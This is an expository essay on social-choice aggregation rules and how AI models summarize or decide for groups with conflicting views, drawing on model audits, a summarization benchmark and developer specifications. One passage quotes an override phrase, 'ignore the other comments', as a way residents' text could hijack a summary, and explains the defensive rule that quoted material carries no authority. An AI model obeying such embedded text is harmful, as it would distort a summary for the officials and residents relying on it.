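# Who chooses the aggregation rule when an AI summarizes a divided group

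## How conflicting views can be combined, and why a summary must choose

Preference aggregation means turning the opinions of several people into one result for the group. Elections do this, and written summaries can too. A council or a citizens' assembly collects comments from people who disagree, and someone condenses them into a page or two for the decision-makers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this condensing. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested such models as summarizers, researchers collected 300 written opinions on each of ten public questions. Few officials will read 300 comments on one question, so a view left out of the summary will probably have no effect on the decision.

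An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the preferences or opinions of several people into one collective result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when Condorcet and Borda defended rival voting systems in France. Several rules are defensible, and they can give different results from the same opinions, so someone has to choose among them. The four main proposals are that the AI system's designer builds in a rule, that the assistant states the rule it followed so that readers can object, that the people concerned choose for themselves, or that the rule changes with the context. All four are based on the assumption that the rules give different results and that a summary must use one.

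### Ten people and three statements

Suppose ten residents of a street disagree about closing it to cars. Six (bloc A) want it closed. Three (bloc B) keep shops there and need deliveries. One (C) cannot walk far and depends on a car. An AI system has drafted three candidate statements and will select one as its summary. Each resident rates each statement from 0 to 10. S1 is a call for full closure, S2 is a call for closure with a morning slot for deliveries, and S3 is a request that the council study the matter.

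| Statement | Each of the six in A | Each of the three in B | C | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| S2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| S3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Social choice theorists call the full list of everyone's ratings or rankings a preference profile. With this same profile, S1 wins under majority rule, S2 under the utilitarian rule and S3 under the maximin rule. A proportional rule selects none of the three. In a ten-sentence summary, it gives six sentences to bloc A's view, three to bloc B's and one to bloc C's.

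### The four rules

Write $u_i(x)$ for the rating that person $i$ gives to statement $x$, and $n$ for the number of people. Under majority rule, $x$ wins if more than half the group prefers it to each rival $y$:

$$|\{i : u_i(x) > u_i(y)\}| > n/2 \quad \text{for every } y \neq x.$$

S1 beats S2 by six votes to four, and beats S3 by the same margin. The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952, which the philosopher Christian List sets out in *Social Choice Theory*. When there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when somebody switches sides (so that one switch breaks a tie). Condorcet's argument applies to questions of fact. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently,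 the majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. His argument is of limited help on the street, where most of the disagreement is about what people want.

The usual complaint about majority rule is that it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. If the summary moves from S2 to S1, each member of bloc A gains two points and each shopkeeper loses six. List reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, total satisfaction is highest if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. With those weights, S2 wins by 19 (three people with six points at stake, plus C with one) to 12 (six people with two points each).

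Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. Condorcet's example has three equal groups. The first prefers x to y to z, the second y to z to x, and the third z to x to y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x, so whatever the summary proposes, two thirds of the people would rather have something else. The street avoids this problem because S1, S2 and S3 lie along a line from most to least drastic, and residents like a statement less the further it lies from their favourite, a pattern economists call single-peaked preferences. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, for an odd number of people with such preferences, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every rival. The street has an even number of residents, ten, but the result still holds because the fifth and sixth along the line both belong to bloc A. According to List, some experimental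 evidence fits the idea that group discussion pushes preferences towards this single-peaked pattern.

The utilitarian rule selects the statement with the highest total rating:

$$\arg\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

For a fixed group, the statement with the highest total also has the highest average. The moral appeal of this rule is that a point of satisfaction counts the same whoever has it, and strong feelings count for more than weak ones. Bloc A gives up two points a head so that the shopkeepers can gain six. But the total does not reflect how satisfaction is distributed. In the standard illustration, given in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010), an outcome worth 101 to one person and 0 to another beats an outcome worth 50 to each. On the street, C rates the winning statement 1 out of 10. C loses four points when S2 is chosen over S3, but the other nine gain 24 between them,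 which outweighs that loss.

The maximin rule, which writers also call egalitarian or Rawlsian, selects the statement whose lowest individual rating is highest:

$$\arg\max_x \min_i u_i(x).$$

The Rawlsian label comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. As List points out, Rawls had basic goods in mind, which differ from satisfaction with a piece of text. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) connects the rule with Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing which member of society they will be. The paper also gives an everyday example, in which a student union president has money for paintings and most members love pop art. If the president buys only what the majority likes, a few members will spend their days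 in an office they detest, so it may be wiser to ensure that nobody is strongly dissatisfied.

One objection to maximin is that it ignores how many people hold each view. Botan and colleagues describe a rule that finds a compromise between two people who disagree, then keeps the same compromise however many newcomers join one side. If bloc A had six thousand members, S3 would still win. The result is awkward even with ten residents, since nine of them prefer S2 to S3 and C's rating alone outweighs theirs. Maximin also risks choosing something bland. Botan and colleagues discuss a related rule that minimizes the gap between the most and least satisfied person. In their example, a kindergarten teacher who wants no child to envy another ends up with toys that none of the children really likes. S3, which everyone rates 5, is somewhat like those toys. Maximin and minimizing the gap are different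 aims, though, and Botan and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both in every case.

A proportional rule gives each part of the group a share of the result that matches its share of the group. A bloc with $g$ members, in a summary of $k$ sentences, receives

$$k \cdot \frac{g}{n}$$

of them. The moral idea is entitlement to a fair share. Endriss states it for the division of goods: each of $n$ people should receive at least $1/n$ of the value that he or she would put on having everything. Nobody loses outright, which neither majority rule nor the utilitarian rule can promise. But the result has to be divisible. A summary can devote six tenths of its length to closure, while a council cannot close six tenths of a decision. Rounding also bites in short texts: in a summary of three sentences the shares are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and C's view most likely vanishes. And the formula presupposes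 that somebody knows who belongs to which bloc, a difficulty that conditions such as "justified representation", from the theory of committee elections, address.

### Rankings, ratings and whose 7 counts

Majority rule needs only each person's ranking of the options, while the utilitarian and maximin rules need ratings. Ratings carry more information, which can change the result. If bloc A rated S2 at 6 instead of 8, no resident's ranking would change, but S2's total would fall to 58 and S1 would win under the utilitarian rule.

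That extra information is usable only if one person's 7 means roughly what another person's 7 means. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it never does. List quotes him as saying that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Endriss remarks more mildly that it may be unreasonable to say that one person likes chocolate more than another likes pumpkin pie. Suppose a point from a shopkeeper stands for half as much feeling as a point from bloc A. Halving the shopkeepers' ratings corrects for this and changes the totals to 61.5 for S1, 59.5 for S2 and 42.5 for S3, so S1 now wins. The ratings alone don't show whether this correction should be made.

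Maximin depends on a different comparison. List separates comparisons of units (is the shopkeeper's gain bigger than the neighbour's loss?) from comparisons of levels (is C worse off than the shopkeeper?). Adding ratings requires the comparison of units, and maximin requires the comparison of levels. The street shows how the two come apart:

- Suppose C is a harsh grader who marks everything five points lower than the others would. With five points added, C's ratings become 5, 6 and 10. All three totals rise by five, so S2 still wins under the utilitarian rule. But the lowest ratings are now 1, 6 and 5, and under maximin the win passes from S3 to S2.
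- Suppose instead that everyone's real satisfaction grows with the square of the number reported, so that the step from 9 to 10 matters far more than the step from 0 to 1. The order of all the ratings is unchanged and S3 still wins under maximin. The totals become 603, 532 and 250, and S1 wins under the utilitarian rule.

One way to lessen the dependence is to multiply the ratings instead of adding them. Economists call the result the Nash product. Endriss shows that doubling or halving all of one person's ratings cannot change the outcome, because every option's product changes by the same factor. For the street, this method selects S2, with a product of about 90 million against about 10 million for S3. S1 scores 0 because C rated it 0, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0 regardless of the other nine ratings. Endriss therefore states the rescaling property only for positive ratings.

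An AI system that works from written comments seldom starts with ratings. It may use a preference predictor, a model that estimates how much a given person would like a given statement. The predictor's training then determines, in effect, how it compares one person's preferences with another's, such as when one resident writes an angry comment and another writes a polite one.

### What Arrow proved, and what he did not

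A natural response to all this is to stay with rankings, which avoid the comparison between people, and to look for the best rule that uses nothing else. Arrow showed in 1951 that the search cannot fully succeed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it, the theorem concerns five demands on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
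- its output is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
- if everybody prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y;
- the group's order of x and y depends only on how the individuals order x and y;
- there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Theorists have argued over the demand about x and y more than the others. Borda's method, in which each person gives three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, violates it. On the street, S2 wins with 23 points, ahead of S1 with 22 and S3 with 15. If the shopkeepers then turn against a study and move S3 from second place to last, S1 wins with 25 points to S2's 23, although nobody has changed their mind about S1 and S2. The same weakness lets people change the result by misreporting their preferences. In the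 original profile, if two members of bloc A falsely ranked S2 last, its score would fall to 21 and S1 would win.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Amartya Sen read it as evidence that rankings contain too little information, and List reports that most social choice theorists now treat it as a guide to trade-offs. The theorem supports this more modest reading, because it rules out one combination of properties but does not make all rules equally bad. Majority rule breaks just one of the five demands, because it sometimes yields cycles. A rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever anyone thinks, is clearly a worse way to summarize a group, even though it also breaks just one demand, the one that unanimous preferences be respected.

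One way around Arrow's theorem is to drop its requirement that a rule work for every conceivable profile. On the street, where preferences are single-peaked, majority rule gives a consistent order of S1, then S2, then S3. Another way is to allow ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a remark that the theorem is about "trying to do too much with too little information". If ratings are comparable between people in the right way, the utilitarian and maximin rules both satisfy suitably adapted versions of all five demands. Even verbal grades such as "good" and "poor" can be enough. For example, a rule can order the options by their median grade. (On the street the medians are 10, 8 and 5, so S1 wins.) Arrow himself acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out the possibility of grading. But if people apply very different standards before they call something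 good, the problem of comparing one person's 7 with another's returns.

Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that, if the ratings are fully comparable, only two kinds of rule meet a short list of demands. The demands include equal treatment of persons, respect for improvements that harm nobody, no influence for people who are indifferent between all the options, and a weak requirement that whoever will be best off anyway does not always get their way. One kind is the utilitarian rule, though its handling of ties may vary. The other is a refined maximin that settles ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. On the street, that means S2 or S3, and the proof gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

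The purpose of the summary may give a reason to choose one rule over another. If the question is one of fact, Condorcet's argument supports going with the majority. If ten people must all sign a text, a low rating from one of them is a serious problem, so maximin, which picks the text whose lowest rating is highest, looks sensible. A record of what people think has little reason to leave out a minority, which favors giving each view space in proportion to its support.

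### Can a summary avoid having a rule?

A sceptic could object that a summarizer can avoid these problems by listing every view with a headcount. It could report that six residents want full closure, three want closure with deliveries, and one wants to keep access by car. The summarizer would not have to choose among the views, and readers could weigh them for themselves.

List notes that, in the standard theory, an aggregation rule is any mapping from profiles to results, whether or not anybody wrote down instructions for it. Any system that returns a text for every set of comments therefore has a rule. We learn little about a system from this, since even one that copied out the comments unchanged would have a rule. But the definition lets us test systems whose designers had no rule in mind. If a text changes when the same comments arrive in a different order, the system fails May's requirement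 that voters be treated equally. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports such order effects, along with thin coverage of minority views, in a test of 18 language models.

Whoever writes the list must decide which comments express the same view. Say bloc A's six members want the street closed for three different reasons: two for cleaner air, two for children's safety and two for quiet. A writer who merges them reports counts of six, three and one. A writer who keeps the reasons apart reports three, two, two, two and one, which makes the shopkeepers the largest group. Both lists are accurate. In List's closely parallel example from voting theory, the option with the most first choices wins with 34 percent, although the other 66 percent of voters rank it last, because its opponents split between two alternatives.

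The summarizer must also choose how much space to give each view. Bloc C gets a third of the text if each view gets one sentence, but a tenth if space is proportional to support. Counting only favourites leaves out that bloc A rates S2 at 8 and that nine residents out of ten prefer S2 to S3, which may be the most useful thing the council could learn. The headline that opens most summaries also depends on the rule. "Most residents want full closure", "Closure with a delivery slot would please residents most overall", "No resident strongly opposes a study" and "Residents remain split" all fairly describe the same profile, but they follow the majority, utilitarian, maximin and proportional rules respectively.

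Whether such decisions sway a reader who also has the headcount is an empirical matter, and Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested it directly. In one set of experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score. Some of them also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Everyone had the full count, and Koehler told the readers of the excerpts how he had picked them. Even so, their estimates separated the acclaimed films from the mediocre ones less sharply, by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations across three experiments. In the last of the three, Koehler asked how far the critics had agreed with one another. Participants with only the count gave an average answer of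 3.63. The opposed excerpts brought it down to 2.53, and two excerpts from typical reviews raised it to 4.48. So the choice of quotations moved the impression of agreement in both directions while the headcount stayed fixed. (Some participants may have been thinking of the two excerpts they had just read when they answered, which would exaggerate the gap.)

A second study, with 393 participants, used real opinions from a panel of economists. On a carbon tax, 93 percent of the panel agreed with the statement and 2 percent disagreed. On the minimum wage, the figures were 38 and 36 percent. Koehler gave every participant the exact numbers, which made it harder for comments to change perceived agreement. Even so, showing one comment from each side lowered perceived agreement considerably on the lopsided questions, though hardly at all on the evenly split ones. The order of the comments had no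 detectable effect on perceived agreement, but it did affect whether participants thought the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The average was 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did. This order effect was one positive result among several measures, so it may not be reliable. The participants were also online workers judging experts, and councillors might not read their residents' comments in the same way.

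Headcounts are still useful. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement stressing the broad expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. A summary that gives the numbers prominently is probably less misleading than one that quotes each side without them, though the numbers correct only part of the distortion.

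The sceptic is right about small cases. The table of the street's ratings, with the size of each bloc, gives the entire profile in a few lines. Anyone can apply any of the four rules to it, and the compiler has favoured none of them, apart from any slight advantage that comes with the top row. When there are only a few distinct views and readers will look at all of them, a full list is a real alternative to picking a rule, because it leaves that choice to the reader.

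The objection weakens as the material grows. Nobody can list 300 free-form comments on a page without merging some and cutting others, and each merger changes the headcounts that were supposed to keep the list neutral. The objection is also weak where opinion is lopsided and the summary quotes one voice from each side, which is where Koehler found the larger distortion. It fails entirely when the group needs a common statement, a single text meant to be acceptable to everyone. The residents can send the council a table of their disagreements, but if the council wants one recommendation from the street, the system drafting it has to choose S1, S2, S3 or some other text, and bloc A, the shopkeepers and C will each have reason to ask how it chose.

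## What AI assistants do when nobody names a rule

Researchers have built AI mediators around explicit aggregation rules, but someone who pastes a disagreement into an ordinary chatbot will seldom mention one. The chatbot may then pick an answer itself or ask how to weigh the people against each other. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) provides direct evidence on which happens, from an audit that sent 18,000 requests to three models current in mid-2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

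### Two people, five options

Each request concerned two people who had to choose one of five options together and had rated all five. Du generated 1,000 of these preference profiles by drawing whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. Another 1,000 came from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For these, Du paired people who had rated at least five of the same films and kept their original scores, which run from half a star to five stars. In 600 profiles of each set, the utilitarian and maximin rules have different winners. One of the random profiles looks like this:

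| Option | You | Other person | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects C and the maximin rule selects D. The audit leaves out the other two main rules, majority and proportional. Majority rule cannot settle a disagreement between two people because a majority would require both to agree, and a proportional rule does not apply when the answer must be a single option that cannot be divided.

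Every model received every profile under three conditions. In the unspecified condition, the user just asked for a joint recommendation. In the retained condition, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user first if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. In the delegated condition, the user let the model decide, within reason, how to weigh the two people's ratings, and asked for a recommendation with a brief explanation.

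Du then used another AI model to label each response by whether it committed to one option. The labeling model saw the request and the response, but not the name of the model being tested or which option won under each of the two rules. Human coders checked 270 responses and agreed with the labeling model on 98.5 to 100 percent of the labels used for the main results.

The table gives the share of responses that committed to one option. The first three columns of figures cover the profiles where the two rules conflict.

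| Model | Conflict, unspecified | Conflict, retained | Conflict, delegated | Same favourite, retained | Different favourites but rules agree, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% | 98.5% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% | 82.8% | 20.3% |

Without instructions about who should choose the rule, all three models nearly always went straight to a recommendation. (GPT didn't in 80 of 1,200 cases, mostly on the random profiles.) The recommendation could still include a reason. On the profile above, GPT recommended C and mentioned that it had the highest combined preference. But the user learned the criterion together with the answer, and had no chance to choose a different one first.

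When the user retained the choice, GPT committed to an option once in 1,200 cases and the other two models never did. This large change partly reflects following instructions, because the request had told the models to consult the user. In at least 99.9 percent of these responses, the model worked out which option each way of combining the ratings would select, showed the user the different results, and asked which approach to use. Du calls this structured deferral. On the profile above, GPT explained that one approach leads to C and another to D, then asked the user to pick. This is more useful than a refusal or a vague remark that tastes differ, because the model has done everything except make the value judgment.

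Asking for a rule has a weakness as a way of letting the group decide, because the model asks only "you", one of the two parties, and the other person has no say. You rated D at 4 and C at 1, while the other person rated D at 4 and C at 9. Once the model has explained that maximin leads to D, asking you for a rule is almost the same as asking which option you want.

The last two columns of the table come from control profiles, which Du included to check whether the models had stopped making recommendations altogether. They hadn't. When both people had the same favourite, GPT and Claude recommended it almost every time. Qwen failed to commit in about one case in six, even though there was nothing to trade off.

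The models diverged when the two people had different favourites but the utilitarian and maximin rules agreed. Suppose one option gets ratings of 10 and 4, and another gets 7 and 8. The second option wins under both rules, but the first person prefers the first option, and a couple who take turns might reasonably choose it. The user had asked the model to check with them whenever reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, so GPT's habit of asking is defensible, and so is Claude's greater willingness to recommend the evident compromise. How often an assistant defers therefore depends on how many rules it judges reasonable.

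### Which option they picked

On the conflict profiles, the models differed widely in how often their answers matched the utilitarian winner. The next table shows the percentage of each model's committed answers that did. Nearly all the other committed answers matched the maximin winner.

| Model | Random ratings, unspecified | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, delegated |
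|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

Two people who ask about films without naming a rule would get the utilitarian choice from Qwen about three times in five and from Claude about one time in four. GPT appears strongly utilitarian on the random ratings but close to evenly split on the film ratings. Du's design doesn't isolate the reason for this drop because the two sets of ratings differ in both scale and spread.

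Telling the models they could choose the rule did not make their choices converge. Du compared the unspecified and delegated answers profile by profile, keeping only cases where both answers matched one of the two rules. Under delegation, Qwen's utilitarian share was 22 percentage points higher on random ratings and 25 points higher on films. Claude's was 8.5 and 13 points higher. GPT's was 14 points lower on random ratings and showed no reliable change on films. The permission itself may not be the cause, because the delegated request also asked for a brief explanation. A high total may be easier to justify in one sentence than a high minimum, but this is a guess and would not explain GPT's results.

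Inability to apply the rules does not explain the differences either. Du told each model to apply each of the two rules by name to 250 of the random profiles, and all 1,500 answers were correct, so a user who knows which rule to ask for can get it.

It is tempting to read the percentages as the rules the models follow, for example that Claude uses the utilitarian rule 44 percent of the time on random ratings. The data don't support that reading, as Du stresses, because several procedures can select the same option. In the profile above, C has the highest total, but it also has the highest single rating, so a model that looked for whatever somebody loves most would choose it too. D has the highest minimum, and it also has the highest Nash product (16, against 9 for C). A model might even use one mixed procedure throughout, such as adding the total to some multiple $w$ of the lowest rating.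 The scores for C and D would then be

$$C: 10 + w \qquad\qquad D: 8 + 4w,$$

and D would win whenever $w$ is greater than 2/3. Over many profiles, a model with a fixed $w$ would sometimes match the utilitarian winner and sometimes the maximin winner, and would seem to switch rules while applying the same one every time. The models' own accounts can't settle the matter, because their explanations do not always match their choices.

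Du sent each model the same prompt twice for 250 conflict profiles, and the selected outcome changed in 8.0 percent of cases for GPT, 10.0 percent for Qwen and 20.4 percent for Claude. Du also presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant or of trip. Compared with the abstract version, the restaurant wording changed 15.2 percent of outcomes for GPT, 17.6 percent for Qwen and 20.0 percent for Claude, and the travel wording changed 14.8, 14.4 and 24.0 percent. Wording thus seems to matter somewhat for GPT and Qwen, but for Claude its effect is hard to distinguish from the variation between identical runs.

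Even so, the models were not tossing coins. If a model picked the utilitarian winner with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the ratings, two runs would disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

With the shares from the random profiles, the formula gives 49 percent for Claude and 48 percent for Qwen, far above the 20 and 10 percent that Du observed. Something about the particular profile, perhaps the size of the sacrifice each option requires, must be affecting their choices. For GPT the formula gives about 9 percent, close to the observed 8, so chance could explain its rare departures from the utilitarian winner. The comparison is rough because the reruns used a separate prompt and a smaller set of profiles.

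A 20 percent chance of a different answer on a second try matters little to a couple choosing a restaurant. It would be more serious for a council, because an official who disliked the first result could run the request again. A council's task also differs from Du's. The audit covered single exchanges about two people, with explicit numbers on a scale that it treated as comparable between them. The film ratings came from people who had scored films separately and had no joint decision in mind. Above all, the models had to choose one option, while a written summary can contain several views and is based on comments without ratings. The models are also aging, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on December 23, 2026.

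### Summaries of written opinions

For text, the closest counterpart is DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* It contains 3,000 opinions on ten questions. Five have two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed the writer's life. Five models wrote 750 summaries from subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a question and judged a summary of other people's opinions. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their own view, how much useful information it gave, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

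Human ratings on that scale are expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model to imitate them, using 3,600 of the human judgments. This automated judge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings that the person would give. It is a preference predictor in the terms of social choice theory. The researchers used it to score summaries from 18 models, whose overall averages ran from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores rose as the input grew from 10 to about 100 comments and then stayed flat.

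To test how well the summaries represented minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes as the minority. For every model, the judge predicted that the summary reflected the minority's views less well than everyone else's. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers had rescaled the ratings so that one point on the five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, which makes the largest gap about two thirds of a rating point and the gap on AI about a sixth.

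The study's second definition of a minority is the most unusual tenth of opinions. To find them, software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for opinions with few close neighbours. Their scores fell short by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, and by 0.036 in an extension to all ten questions. To check whether small groups get low scores merely because they are small, the researchers drew random groups of the same size and found a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

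That control was built to match the groups the software selected, so it is a baseline for gaps of 0.03 or 0.04 and is not directly comparable with the 0.08. A random group would have little reason to score low on the other comparison either. The control shows that the gap is related to which opinions are in the group, but not whether the summaries or the judge cause it, because the judge produced all of these scores.

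The judge is also not very accurate. Its predictions correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is much better than the best general-purpose model in the comparison, at around 0.20, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The judge's training data may have included too few unusual opinions, such as one participant's about using AI to help ferment kombucha, for it to recognize when a summary covers them. That would produce a gap even if the summaries were perfectly fair. The judge could also make a real gap look smaller, because a weak predictor tends to give everybody similar scores. Ratings from the 1,000 participants themselves would have been a more direct test.

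The paper's introduction lists order bias among the findings, but its experiments showed no meaningful sensitivity to the order of the comments. The researchers had two models summarize the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on both questions, and plotted how well the summaries covered the opinion at each position in the list. Coverage fluctuated without rising or falling steadily. This is limited evidence that the models meet May's requirement that a rule treat all voters alike. The test would detect a habit of favouring early comments, but it would not show whether reshuffling the same comments changes the summary.

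### Does thin coverage break a proportional rule?

The paper describes the lower scores of minority opinions as a systematic bias. Whether those scores are unfair depends on the rule the summary should follow, and under a proportional rule a gap may be expected.

On the street, for example, a proportional summary of ten sentences would give most of the text to bloc A's view and one sentence to C's. If asked how well the summary reflects their view, C will probably give it a lower rating than members of A, although everyone has received their proportional share. Closing that gap would mean giving C more space than one person in ten is due, as a maximin summary might.

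Someone who thinks C has been short-changed could reply that a rating should depend on whether a view appears at all. If so, the proportional summary satisfies all three groups, and a low score from C suggests that the summarizer left something out. Raters had to judge how much a summary reflected their perspective, which fits a rating based on space a little better, but different raters may well have judged this in different ways.

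In larger groups, the proportional rule leaves still less for rare views. With 1,000 opinions and a summary of $k$ sentences, a view that ten people share earns

$$k \cdot \frac{10}{1000}$$

sentences. That is a tenth of a sentence in a text of ten, and it takes a hundred sentences to earn a whole one. A view that only one person holds earns nothing in any summary that an official would read. The software picked out opinions precisely because few others resembled them, so a faithful proportional summary would leave out many of the details that make them unusual.

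Neither definition of a minority identifies a bloc whose share one could calculate. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. Its minority therefore includes people who took the same side as others but argued for it in an unusual way, such as a participant who thought tariffs would help restart conversations about race. The self-described minority includes people with quite ordinary views, such as someone who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Only about 9 percent of the people in at least one of the groups are in both.

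A proper test would compare each bloc's share of each summary with its share of the group. If opponents of a policy make up 30 percent of the participants but get 10 percent of the text, the summary breaks the proportional rule. If they get 30 percent of the text and still rate the summary lower, it follows the rule. DeliberationBank's scores cannot distinguish these cases. They are equally compatible with a proportional rule and with a utilitarian or majority rule that favours common views. They are less compatible with maximin, which would raise the lowest scores as far as possible, though limited space could keep those scores low even in a maximin summary.

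The models also had similar gaps. Each model's gap averaged between 0.031 and 0.040 across the ten questions, whereas the models in Du's audit differed by as much as 50 percentage points in how often they matched the utilitarian winner. Perhaps all language models compress opinions in much the same way, or perhaps the gaps are similar because the same judge scored every model.

### What the developers ask for

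OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, which would be a natural place to find a rule for contested opinions. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version rests on five values. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: the model should be faithful to human intent, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. A model could follow all five and still recommend either S2 or S3 to the street.

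Earlier versions had more specific headings. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on the early 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the defaults users could change. The headings by themselves don't set how much room each perspective gets, so C could have a third of the text or a tenth.

The Spec gives more guidance on who should choose. It sets up a chain of command in which the company's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's instructions, and then defaults that give way to context. An official who asks for a summary can therefore also ask for a particular aggregation rule. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave quoted text and attached material no authority over the model's behaviour, and residents'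 comments normally reach a summarizer in one of those forms. Without this provision, anyone could hijack the summary by writing "ignore the other comments". But it also means that "please give the smaller groups a fair hearing" is an instruction if the official writes it and an opinion to be summarized if a resident does. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

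OpenAI defers to users because it does not want to impose its own morality. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, a company that trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is reasonable when users give instructions. When they don't, something else has to determine whether the model recommends C or D, and in Du's unspecified condition it was OpenAI's training. Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage in the Spec which warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Structured deferral would fit that warning well. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, before the revision, so its 93 percent commitment rate can't show whether newer models follow the passage. A user who asks for a recommendation may also want one, and would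 soon tire of an assistant that asked how to weigh the group's preferences for every small decision, such as where to have dinner.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models, but concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision. Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, gave more concrete guidance on politics. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires stating a view so well that its holders would accept the statement as one of their own. This guidance covers how each view is worded. A summary could describe bloc A, the shopkeepers and C in terms that each would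 endorse, and still give them six sentences, three and one, or any other split.

Anthropic's test for political bias comes closer to implying a rule. The company sends a model paired requests from opposing political sides and has another model grade whether the two responses are even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that graders can disagree about what counts as even-handed. As a grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearer and more persuasive, with differences in depth of argument, evidence and structure. Claude graded such pairs as uneven. By Claude's stricter standard, each side should get an equally good answer, regardless of how many people support it.

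That standard is sensible for separate conversations, such as when a shopkeeper and a member of bloc A each ask for help with a letter to the council. Anthropic does not propose it for summaries of a group. Applied to a summary, it would give the six members of bloc A no more room than C. On lopsided questions, equal space would also risk the distortion that Koehler measured, where one comment from each side made experts seem more divided than they were.

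*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes an explicit rule: an answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on each side. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their perspective, even if they dislike its conclusion. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls this "maximum equal approval". A small camp counts as much as a large one because approval is measured by side. The rule somewhat resembles maximin because it gives weight to the less satisfied side.

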